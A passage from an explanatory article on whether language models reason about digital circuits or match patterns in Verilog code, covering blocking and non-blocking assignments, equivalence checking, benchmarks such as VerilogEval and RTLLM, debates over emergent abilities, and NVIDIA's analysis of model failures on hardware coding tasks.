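# Do language models reason about circuits, or match patterns in hardware code?

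## What does a language model do when it works on a hardware design?

Engineers write digital circuits as text in a hardware description language (HDL). The most widely used is Verilog, which dates from 1984, along with its extension SystemVerilog; VHDL is the main alternative. Because chips start out as text, large language models can work on them. A model can write a circuit from an English description, explain an existing one, or look for a fault in it, and many models do well on the standard tests. They might do so by working out what a circuit does, or by reproducing regularities in the hardware code they saw in training. Understanding the difference first requires understanding what a circuit does beyond the text that describes it.

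### From text to circuit

Each signal in a digital circuit is 0 or 1. Part of the circuit is combinational logic, made of gates whose outputs depend only on their current inputs. For example, the Verilog line `assign y = a & b;` describes an AND gate, whose output y is 1 only when a and b are both 1. The rest is sequential logic, which stores values in memory cells called registers. The clock is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. A register holds its value until the next clock tick, then takes a new one. Engineers mostly write at the register-transfer level (RTL), describing the registers and the logic that determines their next values at each tick. A synthesis tool then turns this description into a network of gates.

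A Verilog design describes components that all operate at once, although its syntax resembles that of C, in which a program lists instructions for a processor to carry out one after another. Swapping two `assign` lines in a Verilog file doesn't change the hardware, because each line describes a piece of wiring. Baartmans, Ensinger and colleagues (2025) warn in *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* that a model trained mainly on ordinary software may treat two such components as running in the order they appear in the code.

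### Two registers that swap

Here is a complete circuit with two one-bit registers, a and b, which exchange values at every tick:

```verilog
module swap (input clk, input reset,
             output reg a, output reg b);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) begin
      a <= 0;
      b <= 1;
    end else begin
      a <= b;
      b <= a;
    end
endmodule
```

The first two lines name the module (Verilog's unit of design) and list its connections. The word `reg` marks a and b as signals that keep their value between assignments. The `always` line makes everything below it run each time the clock rises. If reset is 1 at that moment, a becomes 0 and b becomes 1. Otherwise a takes the value of b, and b takes the value of a.

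The symbol `<=` is a non-blocking assignment. *Nonblocking Assignments in Verilog Synthesis, Coding Styles That Kill!* (Cummings, 2000) describes it as a two-step process. The simulator first evaluates the right-hand sides, then updates the left-hand sides at the end of the time step. If `a` is 0 and `b` is 1, the assignments `a <= b` and `b <= a` swap the two values, because the simulator reads both before it changes either. Physical registers behave the same way, since each one samples its input while the other still outputs its old value.

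Replacing every `<=` with `=` makes the assignments blocking, so each one finishes before the next statement starts. The line `a = b` sets `a` to 1. The line `b = a` then uses the new value of `a`, so `b` is also 1. The old value of `a` is lost, and only a reset can restore it.

| Moment | a, b with `<=` | a, b with `=` |
|---|---|---|
| After reset | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| After tick 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| After tick 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
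| After tick 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two files differ by four characters. Sutherland (1996), in *Understanding Verilog Blocking and Non-blocking Assignments*, gave a conference audience the same puzzle using the two halves of a 16-bit word. In Cummings's trickier version, each register has its own `always` block. With blocking assignment, both registers end up at 1 or both at 0, depending on which block the simulator runs first, and the language standard permits either order.

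Conversely, a visible change to the text can leave the circuit unchanged. Cummings describes a chain of three registers that should pass a value along by one place per clock tick. Written as `q1 = d; q2 = q1; q3 = q2;`, the chain collapses into a single register because the input passes through all three assignments in one tick. Reversing the order of the statements fixes this. With `<=` in place of `=`, the statements work in any order.

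Cummings gives eight guidelines, the first of which is to use non-blocking assignment for sequential logic, and encourages newcomers to memorise them until they understand the reasons. Anyone who follows that first rule will write a correct swap without tracing any values. Working out what the blocking version contains after three ticks, however, does require tracing them. A language model can follow the rule too, so a correct swap circuit is weak evidence that the model can predict what an incorrect one does.

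Many circuits with memory are finite-state machines (FSMs), which are always in one of a fixed set of states and move between them according to their inputs. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that detects two 1s in a row in a stream of bits. It has three states, A, B and C. A 1 moves it from A to B, from B to C, and then keeps it in C, while a 0 returns it to A from any state. The output is 1 only in state C. Starting in A, the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 take it through B, C, A, B, C, C, with outputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The letters are identifiers, which are names the designer chooses that have no effect on behaviour. If the states were called RED, AMBER and GREEN, the outputs would be the same, but a hurried reader might think the machine controlled a traffic light.

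### How to tell whether a circuit is correct

The usual check is a testbench, code that feeds inputs to a circuit in simulation and checks its outputs. It can compare them with a list of correct answers or with the outputs of a trusted reference design run alongside the new one. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible input combinations, about 18 billion billion, and a simulator that tried a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years to finish. Testbenches therefore try only a sample of the possible inputs. *RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one of the two standard tests described below, states that a design can pass all its test cases and still be wrong.

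Equivalence checking compares two circuits without sampling inputs. A tool feeds both circuits the same inputs and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. It then combines the XOR outputs with an OR gate. The resulting circuit has a single output, which is 1 only when the original two disagree. The tool translates this circuit into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they give an input on which the designs differ. If it proves that none exist, the designs agree on every possible input.

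Suppose one circuit computes "not (a and b)" and another computes "(not a) or (not b)". They are written differently but give the same output for every input, and the solver proves this. If the second circuit used "and" instead of "or", the solver would return an input such as a = 1, b = 0, for which the first circuit gives 1 and the second gives 0.

Registers make equivalence harder to check. The tool has to compare the designs over sequences of inputs from reset onwards, and two designs may number their states differently but behave the same. The number of states is still finite, so a procedure can in principle decide whether any two designs are equivalent, whereas no procedure can do this for every pair of software programs. This unusually exact test of correctness makes hardware a good place to study whether a model understands what it writes, because an experimenter can rewrite a circuit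 until it looks nothing like the original and prove that its behaviour has not changed.

Checking equivalence with a solver has two limits. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so it can't handle some large designs. Also, the check only compares a design with a reference, which may be wrong or may not match the English description. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTL-BenchLS*, a recent large benchmark, that some failures on existing tests come from flaws in the problems. Early benchmarks relied on simulation alone; according to *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), a later one, VeriThoughts, introduced equivalence checking.

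### Writing a circuit and analysing one

"Working on a hardware design" covers several jobs, which call for different things.

| Task | The model starts from | It produces | A checker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a design | A description | HDL code | A testbench or equivalence checking |
| Explaining a design | HDL code | A description | Human graders, another model, or a rebuilt circuit |
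| Predicting outputs | HDL code and inputs | Signal values | Simulation |
| Finding faults | Faulty code, usually with a description | A location or a repair | The known fault, or equivalence to the correct design |
| Writing assertions | A description, the code, or both | Formal statements of what must hold | A formal verification tool |

An assertion for the swap circuit might state that, after a reset, a and b always differ. A formal tool can prove this for the version with `<=` and will find a counterexample for the version with `=`. The assertion "a is either 0 or 1" also holds, but it is useless because a good assertion must be one that a broken design would violate.

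*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a much longer list of tasks. Its benchmark, CVDP, has 783 problems in 13 categories, which about 35 hardware engineers wrote from scratch. It separates generation from comprehension and counts debugging and assertions as generation, presumably because the answer is code. To tell reasoning from pattern matching, it seems better to divide the tasks by what the model has to start from. Explaining, predicting outputs and finding faults all count as analysis, because the right answer depends on the particular circuit the model is given. Writing assertions counts as analysis when the model derives them from the code, but is closer to translation when it derives them from an English specification.

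A language model that can write hardware code may still fail to analyze it, because writing allows more freedom. A request for a four-bit counter has many correct answers, so a model can meet it by template retrieval, which means producing familiar code that usually goes with similar requests. When the model analyzes a design, its answer must describe that particular code. If a counter skips the value 9, for example, a description of an ordinary counter is wrong.

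Baartmans and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a design with two outputs, one that ANDs four 8-bit numbers and one that adds three. They asked it for the critical path, the slowest route through the circuit. The model chose the ANDs, which involve more operations. The additions are slower because an adder has to pass carries from one bit to the next. The Verilog doesn't show these carries, so a reader has to know what hardware a plus sign stands for.

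Explanations are the hardest output to grade. *DeepRTL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for grading them, built from 100 modules that engineers had described. It used text embeddings and GPT-4 to score how close a model's descriptions were in meaning to the engineers' own. Baartmans and colleagues object that similarity measures can miss an omission that would ruin the design. They suggest having a model rebuild the circuit from the explanation alone, then checking whether the two circuits are equivalent.

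Wang and colleagues turned that idea into a test they call the round trip. One model, CodeV-R1, had extra training in writing Verilog. It solved 68.8% of the VerilogEval problems (described below) when it wrote from the given descriptions, but only 0.2% when it had to describe the finished circuit and then rebuild it from its own description. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, which requires two successes in a row and gives zero to any description that contains code or runs too long. Even so, such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing a circuit and understanding one are a single skill.

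### How models are trained and scored

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and code, of which hardware code is only a small part. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. Developers then tune it, for example on pairs of requests and good answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. VerilogEval, for instance, tuned models on 8,502 Verilog modules paired with descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written. Next-token training doesn't directly reward a correct account of a circuit's behaviour, but a model may still acquire one, since knowing what a circuit does helps in predicting what its designer wrote next. Many newer systems are also agents that can run a simulator and revise their work. This is useful to an engineer but makes it harder to tell whether the model reasons, because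 the simulator may be doing the part that would have required reasoning.

A model can give a different answer each time, so testers usually sample it repeatedly. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single attempt solves. Pass@k allows k attempts and counts a problem as solved if at least one passes. With n samples per problem, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is the average over all problems of

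pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are wrong. For a problem with 5 correct answers in 20 samples, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is about 81%. The same model can thus look weak or strong depending on k. Pass@1 is closer to what a user who asks once will get, while a high pass@5 shows only that a right answer is somewhere within the model's reach.

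Most published scores come from two tests. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) contains 156 problems from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog through exercises. The problems range from reversing eight bits to building complex state machines, and each requires one module that uses no others. Many of the originals relied on pictures, so the team rewrote circuit diagrams as prose and state diagrams as lists of transitions. The testbench compares each answer with a reference design on hand-made and random inputs, for up to several thousand clock cycles. *VerilogEval* also includes 143 descriptions that GPT-3.5 generated from the solutions. These often follow the code line by line, so they test translation more than design.

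The first version of RTLLM has 30 designs. Eleven are arithmetic circuits such as adders and multipliers, and the largest design is a simplified processor of 518 lines. Each comes with a description, a testbench and a reference design by a human engineer. The second version has 50 designs, which *HDLCoRe* (2025) lists in four groups: arithmetic, memory, control and miscellaneous. RTLLM's descriptions also specify the module's name, and a model can infer much about the circuit from a name like `adder_32bit` alone.

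Both tests measure how well a model writes code, mostly on small, self-contained problems, as *ACE-RTL* (2026) notes. Both have been public since 2023, so their answers may be in training data.

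## What would separate reasoning about a circuit from matching patterns in code?

A model that saw a test's answers during training can score well by repeating them. There are other ways to be right without working out what a circuit does, and some of them reach much further beyond the training data than others. It therefore helps to think of a scale, with pure repetition at one end and a general method at the other. Here is a small circuit with a misleading name:

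```verilog
module up_counter (input clk, input reset,
                   output reg [2:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) q <= 0;
    else case (q)
      0: q <= 5;
      1: q <= 6;
      2: q <= 7;
      3: q <= 4;
      4: q <= 0;
      5: q <= 2;
      6: q <= 3;
      7: q <= 1;
    endcase
endmodule
```

The register q has three bits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 7. At each clock tick, the `case` block selects the line that begins with q's current value and loads the number on the right into q. Starting from 0, the circuit steps through 5, 2, 7, 1, 6, 3 and 4, then returns to 0. An ordinary up-counter would go 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

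One test is to ask a model what q holds five clock ticks after it holds 0. Tracing the code line by line gives 6, but a model that relies on the name will answer 5. A random guess has a one in eight chance of being right.

### Five ways to reach an answer

Word-for-word recall is the lowest point on the scale and works only if the same module and question appeared in the training data. Template retrieval is slightly higher, because the model can make small edits to familiar code, such as changing a counter's width from four bits to three. A model using template retrieval would probably treat the module above as a standard counter in an odd layout.

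A model that relies on names can answer correctly on many designs it has never seen, because engineers usually name things accurately. Here, it could guess 5 from the name `up_counter` alone.

Partial rules use the logic of the code but hold only for common designs. One such rule is that a counter adds the same amount at every tick. The circuit's first three steps fit this rule, because adding 5 each time and wrapping round at 8 gives 0, 5, 2, 7. Under the rule, the next two values would be 4 and 1, but the circuit goes to 1 and 6.

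A general procedure, such as tracing, is at the top of the scale. To trace a circuit, a model finds the line for the present state in the table, writes down the next state, and repeats. This works for a table of any size. It is circuit reasoning because the answer depends on what the circuit does and the method carries over to unfamiliar circuits. A model can also reason without tracing every tick if, for example, it notices that the states repeat every eight ticks and so answers a question about tick 53 in five steps.

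Wrong answers can help to identify the method, provided the questions are well chosen:

| Method | Answer after 4 ticks | Answer after 5 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the name | 4 | 5 |
| Adding 5 at every tick | 4 | 1 |
| Tracing, but stopping one tick early | 7 | 1 |
| Tracing correctly | 1 | 6 |

It takes both questions to separate all four methods. A question about two ticks would be nearly useless, because going by the name, applying the add-5 rule and tracing correctly all give 2.

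### One model, several methods

A neural network can use several methods at once, because it has many pathways that run in parallel and training strengthens whatever helps predict the next token. Most modules called `up_counter` do count up, so a shortcut based on the name is useful even to a model that can also trace the circuit.

Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence of such mixtures. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

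Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in several language models. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and many such neurons together explained most of the models' accuracy. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both memorisation and a robust algorithm. It belongs with partial rules on the scale above. In hardware code, the equivalent might be neurons that respond separately to a reset line, a bit width and a `+ 1`, and together make the model more likely to answer "counter".

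Both studies looked at short sums that the models did without writing out steps. Many newer models write long chains of steps before they answer, which makes it easier to trace a circuit. The same model might trace a circuit when it can write out the steps, but rely on the circuit's name when it has to answer immediately.

### Can a learned procedure be reasoning?

A model can learn a procedure through statistical training, and the procedure can arguably still be reasoning. Some people deny that a system trained to predict text can reason at all, because everything it does is statistical, but that describes how the model learned the procedure rather than what the procedure does. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and found that the model represented "Texas" internally on the way to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation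 with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts, and the intermediate step affected the result. By the same argument, a network that looks up a circuit's next state and repeats the process is tracing the circuit, however it learned to do so.

Others want to see success on unfamiliar cases before they call it reasoning. On an ordinary, accurately named counter, every method on the scale can give the right answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, add that a good score is weaker evidence when a system has learned so much from its training data. They compare language models to calculators, which outdo people at arithmetic but can't adapt their rules to a new kind of problem. They ask for evidence that a model has formed compact internal concepts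 and can use them across different tasks. AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so the view that models only recite is untenable in general, but those results don't show what models do with hardware code.

The first position is right that the origin of a procedure doesn't matter, and the second is right that familiar circuits can't show whether a model has one. The remaining dispute is over how far a model's score may fall on unfamiliar circuits before the drop counts against reasoning. People also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when they have little time, but *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that they still have the underlying competence and can show it given enough time to think and revise. A fair test should also give a model enough time to think and revise.

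### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

| Explanation | Names change, behaviour stays the same | Structure is unfamiliar | Circuit or run gets larger | Rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall | Fails unless the model also saw the renamed text | Fails | Fails | Gives the old answer |
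| Template retrieval | Small drop, since the layout is still familiar | Describes the familiar design instead | Holds for standard sizes | Follows the old rules |
| Shortcuts keyed to names | Drops to guessing with neutral names; follows misleading ones | Right only if the name fits | Little change while the name fits | Follows the old rules |
| Partial rules | Little change | Right where the rule applies, wrong in a regular pattern elsewhere | Little change while the rule applies | Mostly follows the old rules |
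| General procedure | No change | Little change | Declines as slips add up | Follows the new rules, perhaps with more slips |

For example, if an experimenter renames `up_counter` to `m1`, a model that relied on the name no longer has the cue for 5, while one that traces the code still outputs 6. The experimenter could also change the rules by telling the model that the `case` block runs twice per tick in this dialect. Five ticks then mean ten steps, so the right answer becomes 2, but a model that applies the ordinary Verilog rules will still output 6.

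No single column is enough. A model that uses partial rules and a model that retrieves templates by their layout can both pass every renaming test. Real models also mix methods, so their results will often fall between two rows.

Wu and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general method, the counterfactual task. They treat a task as a function that turns an input into an output under certain conditions, such as the number base in arithmetic. The experimenter keeps the function the same and replaces the usual conditions with less common ones. A model with a general procedure should do about as well under both, while a model whose method is tied to the usual conditions should do worse under the new ones.

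They built 11 such tasks and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from 2023. One task was two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Another used an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and a third was chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. In most cases the models beat random guessing under the changed conditions but did clearly worse than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, extended the approach by redefining symbols such as + and −.

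Other results in the study suggest that the models used a mixture of methods. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which suggests that it had memorised some base-10 results. But models that did better under the usual conditions mostly did better under the changed ones too, so part of their skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together.

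A low score might mean that the model misunderstood the changed conditions. To rule this out, each task included an easy control question. For base 9, the question was which number comes after a given one. A control question for the scrambled counter could ask which state follows 7, since the answer is 1 in the scrambled counter and 0 in an ordinary one. Asking what follows 3 wouldn't distinguish the two counters, because both go to 4.

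Difficulty is harder to control. Base 11 has an extra digit, so adding in it may be harder for any method. Finding an ordinary counter's state after five ticks takes one addition, but the scrambled counter takes five look-ups, so even a model that reasons well may do worse on it. A better comparison would keep the scrambled table and change only its name, or write the ordinary counter as a table of eight lines too. Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. A condition that looks unusual may still be common somewhere in the training data, and the test will then overstate how well the model reasons.

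### Do abilities appear suddenly?

People often call a model's reasoning "emergent". In one sense of the word, an emergent ability is one that nobody trained the model for directly. Tracing a circuit would qualify in a model that had only learned to predict text. It is less clear whether it would qualify in a model like CodeV-R1, which had extra training in writing Verilog.

"Emergent" can also describe an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports that in three-digit addition, a famous case, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers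 in the network) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

If abilities can arrive this suddenly, we can infer little about newer models from the weak results of older ones. A jump in ability might also mark the point where a model stopped matching patterns and learned a procedure.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, object that the scoring can create the jump. Suppose an answer takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it earns credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, then

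P(whole answer right) = pⁿ.

For a task of 50 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A modest improvement in a model's per-step accuracy, from 95% to 99%, looks like a new ability on a chart of whole-answer accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sharp jump became a smooth improvement, even though the models' outputs were the same. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that graded multiple-choice answers as right or wrong. They acknowledge that steps aren't really independent, and they don't claim that genuine emergence is impossible.

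The objection explains a good deal, but later work has found limits to it. Berti and colleagues point out that partial credit can mislead too. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, yet the answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. Scores on two multiple-choice tests still improved sharply once the models' prediction error in training fell below a certain level.

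Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small networks of different sizes and with different random starting points. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't, and the split remained when error was measured on a continuous scale. Above a minimum size, the share that learned the task rose steadily with size. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success change only gradually.

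*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps in performance but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging results from easy and hard problems together can also produce an apparent threshold. Krakauer and colleagues think that only a new and simpler internal organisation would show that something had emerged, whatever the shape of the performance curve.

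Hardware tests are especially prone to the scoring problem. A testbench may run for thousands of clock cycles, and one wrong output fails the design. A sharp rise in pass@1 between model generations is therefore weak evidence that the newer models work differently. For a question about a circuit's state, asking for the state at every tick and scoring each answer is more informative.

The formula also gives the run length at which the chance of a perfect run falls to one half, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates as ln(0.5) / ln(p). This is about 14 steps at 95% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

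In practice p changes during the run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Each step took one look-up and one addition, much like tracing a table of states. Qwen3-32B, an open model that had to answer without written working, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on, partly because models made more errors when their earlier errors were in their context. Earlier errors didn't have this effect on models that reasoned in writing first, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

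Sinha and colleagues argue that failing at a long task is different from being unable to reason. A model whose score falls on longer runs may therefore still be tracing the circuit, and the pattern of its errors is better evidence than the score. A model that slips while tracing `up_counter` will make different mistakes on different attempts, while one that relies on the name will keep giving the number that an ordinary counter would have reached.

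## How well do models do on hardware tasks, and what do their errors show?

On VerilogEval, the best models now solve about nine problems in ten at the first attempt. The most detailed study of the remaining failures is *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA. It tested 17 models ten times on each of the 156 problems in VerilogEval's first version. The models had to answer in a single turn, without a compiler or simulator. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass@1, at 90.8%, followed by GPT-5.3 Codex at 89.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.3%.

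### Four levels of failure

The team sorted failed attempts by the stage where they failed. At the first stage, the compiler can't parse the text, for example because the model left out an `end`. At the second, the text parses but breaks a rule that a tool can check without running the circuit. For example, the model might assign to an output inside an `always` block without declaring that output as `reg`.

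The other two levels cover designs that compile but give wrong outputs in simulation. If another of the model's ten attempts at the same problem passed, the failure counts as "solvable". The example is a counter that should go from 0 to 9 and then return to 0:

```verilog
if (rst) cnt <= 0;
else if (cnt >= 10) cnt <= 0;
else cnt <= cnt + 1;
```

When `cnt` is 9, the test `cnt >= 10` is false, so the counter goes on to 10 before it wraps. Changing the test to `cnt == 9` fixes it.

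A failure counts as "unsolvable" if none of the ten attempts passed. The example is a four-bit linear-feedback shift register. At each clock tick, it moves every bit up one place and fills the lowest place with the XOR of certain older bits, called taps. The problem specifies the taps with the polynomial x⁴ + x³ + 1, meaning the fourth and third bits, which are `q[3]` and `q[2]` because Verilog numbers bits from 0. The failing answer shifts correctly but gets the feedback wrong. With the right taps, the register goes through all 15 non-zero values before it repeats, but with `q[3]` and `q[1]`, a register that starts at 0001 would repeat after six.

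Both mistakes are in a single expression. The labels describe how a model has done on a problem, so the same wrong line can be "solvable" for one model and "unsolvable" for another.

These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all attempts. The last column is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts that compiled.

| Model | Syntax | Static rules | Wrong, but another attempt passed | Wrong, and no attempt passed | Passed | Passed, of those that compiled |
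|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 86.3 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 81.7 | 83 |
| CodeV-R1-Distill-7B | 2.5 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 66.3 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 64.4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.4 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 33 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores far below GPT-5.4 overall, but when its code compiles, it is correct more often than GPT-5.4's. A pass@1 ranking therefore mixes the ability to write code that compiles with the ability to write code that works correctly.

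### Six problems that no model solved

Liu and colleagues also split the problems by type. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at arithmetic and 95.6% of attempts at finite-state machines, but only 71.7% at what they call sequential logic, 23 problems about flip-flops (one-bit registers), edge detectors and similar parts. Its next-lowest score was 79.0%, on multiplexers, which choose between inputs. The low score on sequential logic suggests that even the best model struggles with circuits that have memory.

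However, much of the shortfall comes from a few odd problems. Together, the 17 models solved 150 of the 156 problems. Four of the six unsolved problems are in the sequential group, and the other two are among the ten multiplexer problems. If no model can solve those six, Opus 4.6's scores work out to about 87% on the other 19 sequential problems and 99% on the other eight multiplexer problems.

Liu and colleagues attribute the six failures to complex reasoning over time or non-standard specifications. One of the six failed problems requires only eight flip-flops that update when the clock rises. The obvious answer is one line, `always @(posedge clk) q <= d;`, and models that can write a branch predictor can very likely write that too.

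A more likely explanation is the registers' starting value. None of the four sequential problems has a reset input, and in simulation a register holds an "unknown" value until something sets it. If the reference design starts at 0 and the model's starts at unknown, the testbench may report a mismatch even though the model built what the description asked for. Another of the four is a flip-flop that stores the XOR of an input and its own output. The XOR of an unknown value with any other value is also unknown, so a design that follows the description would never produce a known output in simulation.

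Other teams have found this kind of fault in the benchmark. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven older models on the same version of VerilogEval, and all seven failed the same 21 problems. Engineers confirmed that 14 of those were flawed, some because the testbench required a starting value that wasn't in the description. *EvolVE* (2026) describes a corrected edition of the second version, in which engineers added a reset to several problems and fixed a multiplexer whose logic didn't match the stated rule for choosing an input. This is probably one of the two multiplexer problems that every model failed, but the match is uncertain because *EvolVE* lists the problems by number. A user in the forum thread *DFF, incorrect initialization?* had trouble with the website versions of two of the four sequential problems, and also suspected that the starting value was the cause.

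Opus 4.6 failed ten problems on all ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed eight. Both counts include six problems that no model solved, which leaves four for Opus and two for Gemini that at least one other model solved.

Flawed problems don't explain all the errors. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the flawed descriptions, GPT-4o's score rose by 3.8 points but Claude 3.7's fell by 0.3, so the older models had real weaknesses too, unless the rewrites left some flaws in place. NVIDIA classifies none of the six unsolved problems as state machines, yet GPT-5.4 passed only 68.1% of attempts at state machines and GPT-5.1 only 50.6%, while both passed more than 90% at arithmetic. Circuits with memory were still harder for most models, but by early 2026 the best models no longer had trouble with state machines of this size.

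### Does pretraining set the limit?

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to write hardware code "remains strictly bounded by pretraining knowledge". They give three main reasons, each of which has a weakness: some problems stay unsolved however often a model tries them, extra training teaches models to write code that compiles while functional failures rise, and training on a type of problem doesn't predict success on it. If they are right, models are nearer the retrieval end of the scale, since a general procedure should also work on circuits that a model's training data didn't cover.

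#### Ten attempts are too few

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. With a 1% chance, it will fail all ten 90% of the time. The team acknowledges that more attempts could move some problems from "unsolvable" to "solvable".

The sampling temperature makes this worse. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature T, a token with original probability p is chosen with probability proportional to p^(1/T). NVIDIA used 0.2, which raises each p to the fifth power. Suppose whether a design is correct depends on one token, and the model gives the right choice a 30% probability and the wrong one 70%. At temperature 1, ten attempts would include at least one right choice 97% of the time. At 0.2, the right choice's probability falls to 1.4%, and ten attempts would include it about 13% of the time. Models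 that reason at length before they answer make many such choices, so their attempts vary more than this.

*EvolVE* measured how much extra attempts help on VerilogEval's second version, at a temperature of 0.6. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.0% of the problems within 15 attempts and 95.5% within 300, so it could solve seven problems that it had seemed unable to solve after 15 attempts. Siliconmind-7B, a much smaller model trained on Verilog, went from 82.1% to 91.7%, a difference of 15 problems.

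The same reasoning applies to the 150 problems that the 17 models solved between them. Liu and colleagues take this result as a sign that different models have different gaps in their knowledge. That may be true, but the result may also reflect the number of attempts, since 17 models with ten attempts each make 170 attempts at every problem.

#### More code compiles, so more code can fail

The team compared models before and after two kinds of extra training, fine-tuning on hardware examples and reinforcement learning. They ran the reinforcement learning themselves on two versions of K2-Think, an open reasoning model. In each of about 500 steps, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight problems. Each attempt earned 1 point for passing the testbench and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, and training favoured attempts that scored above the average for the same problem.

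| Training | Didn't compile | Failed in simulation | Passed | Passed, of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to CodeV-R1-Distill-7B | 63.9 → 5.2 | 24.1 → 28.5 | 11.9 → 66.3 | 33 → 70 |
| Fine-tuning, DS-R1-Distill-32B to ScaleRTL-32B | 35.7 → 3.0 | 15.3 → 22.0 | 49.0 → 75.0 | 76 → 77 |
| Reinforcement learning, K2-Think-SFT | 22.3 → 11.6 | 13.1 → 16.6 | 64.5 → 71.8 | 83 → 81 |
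| Reinforcement learning, K2-Think | 18.8 → 10.3 | 14.0 → 16.7 | 67.1 → 73.1 | 83 → 81 |

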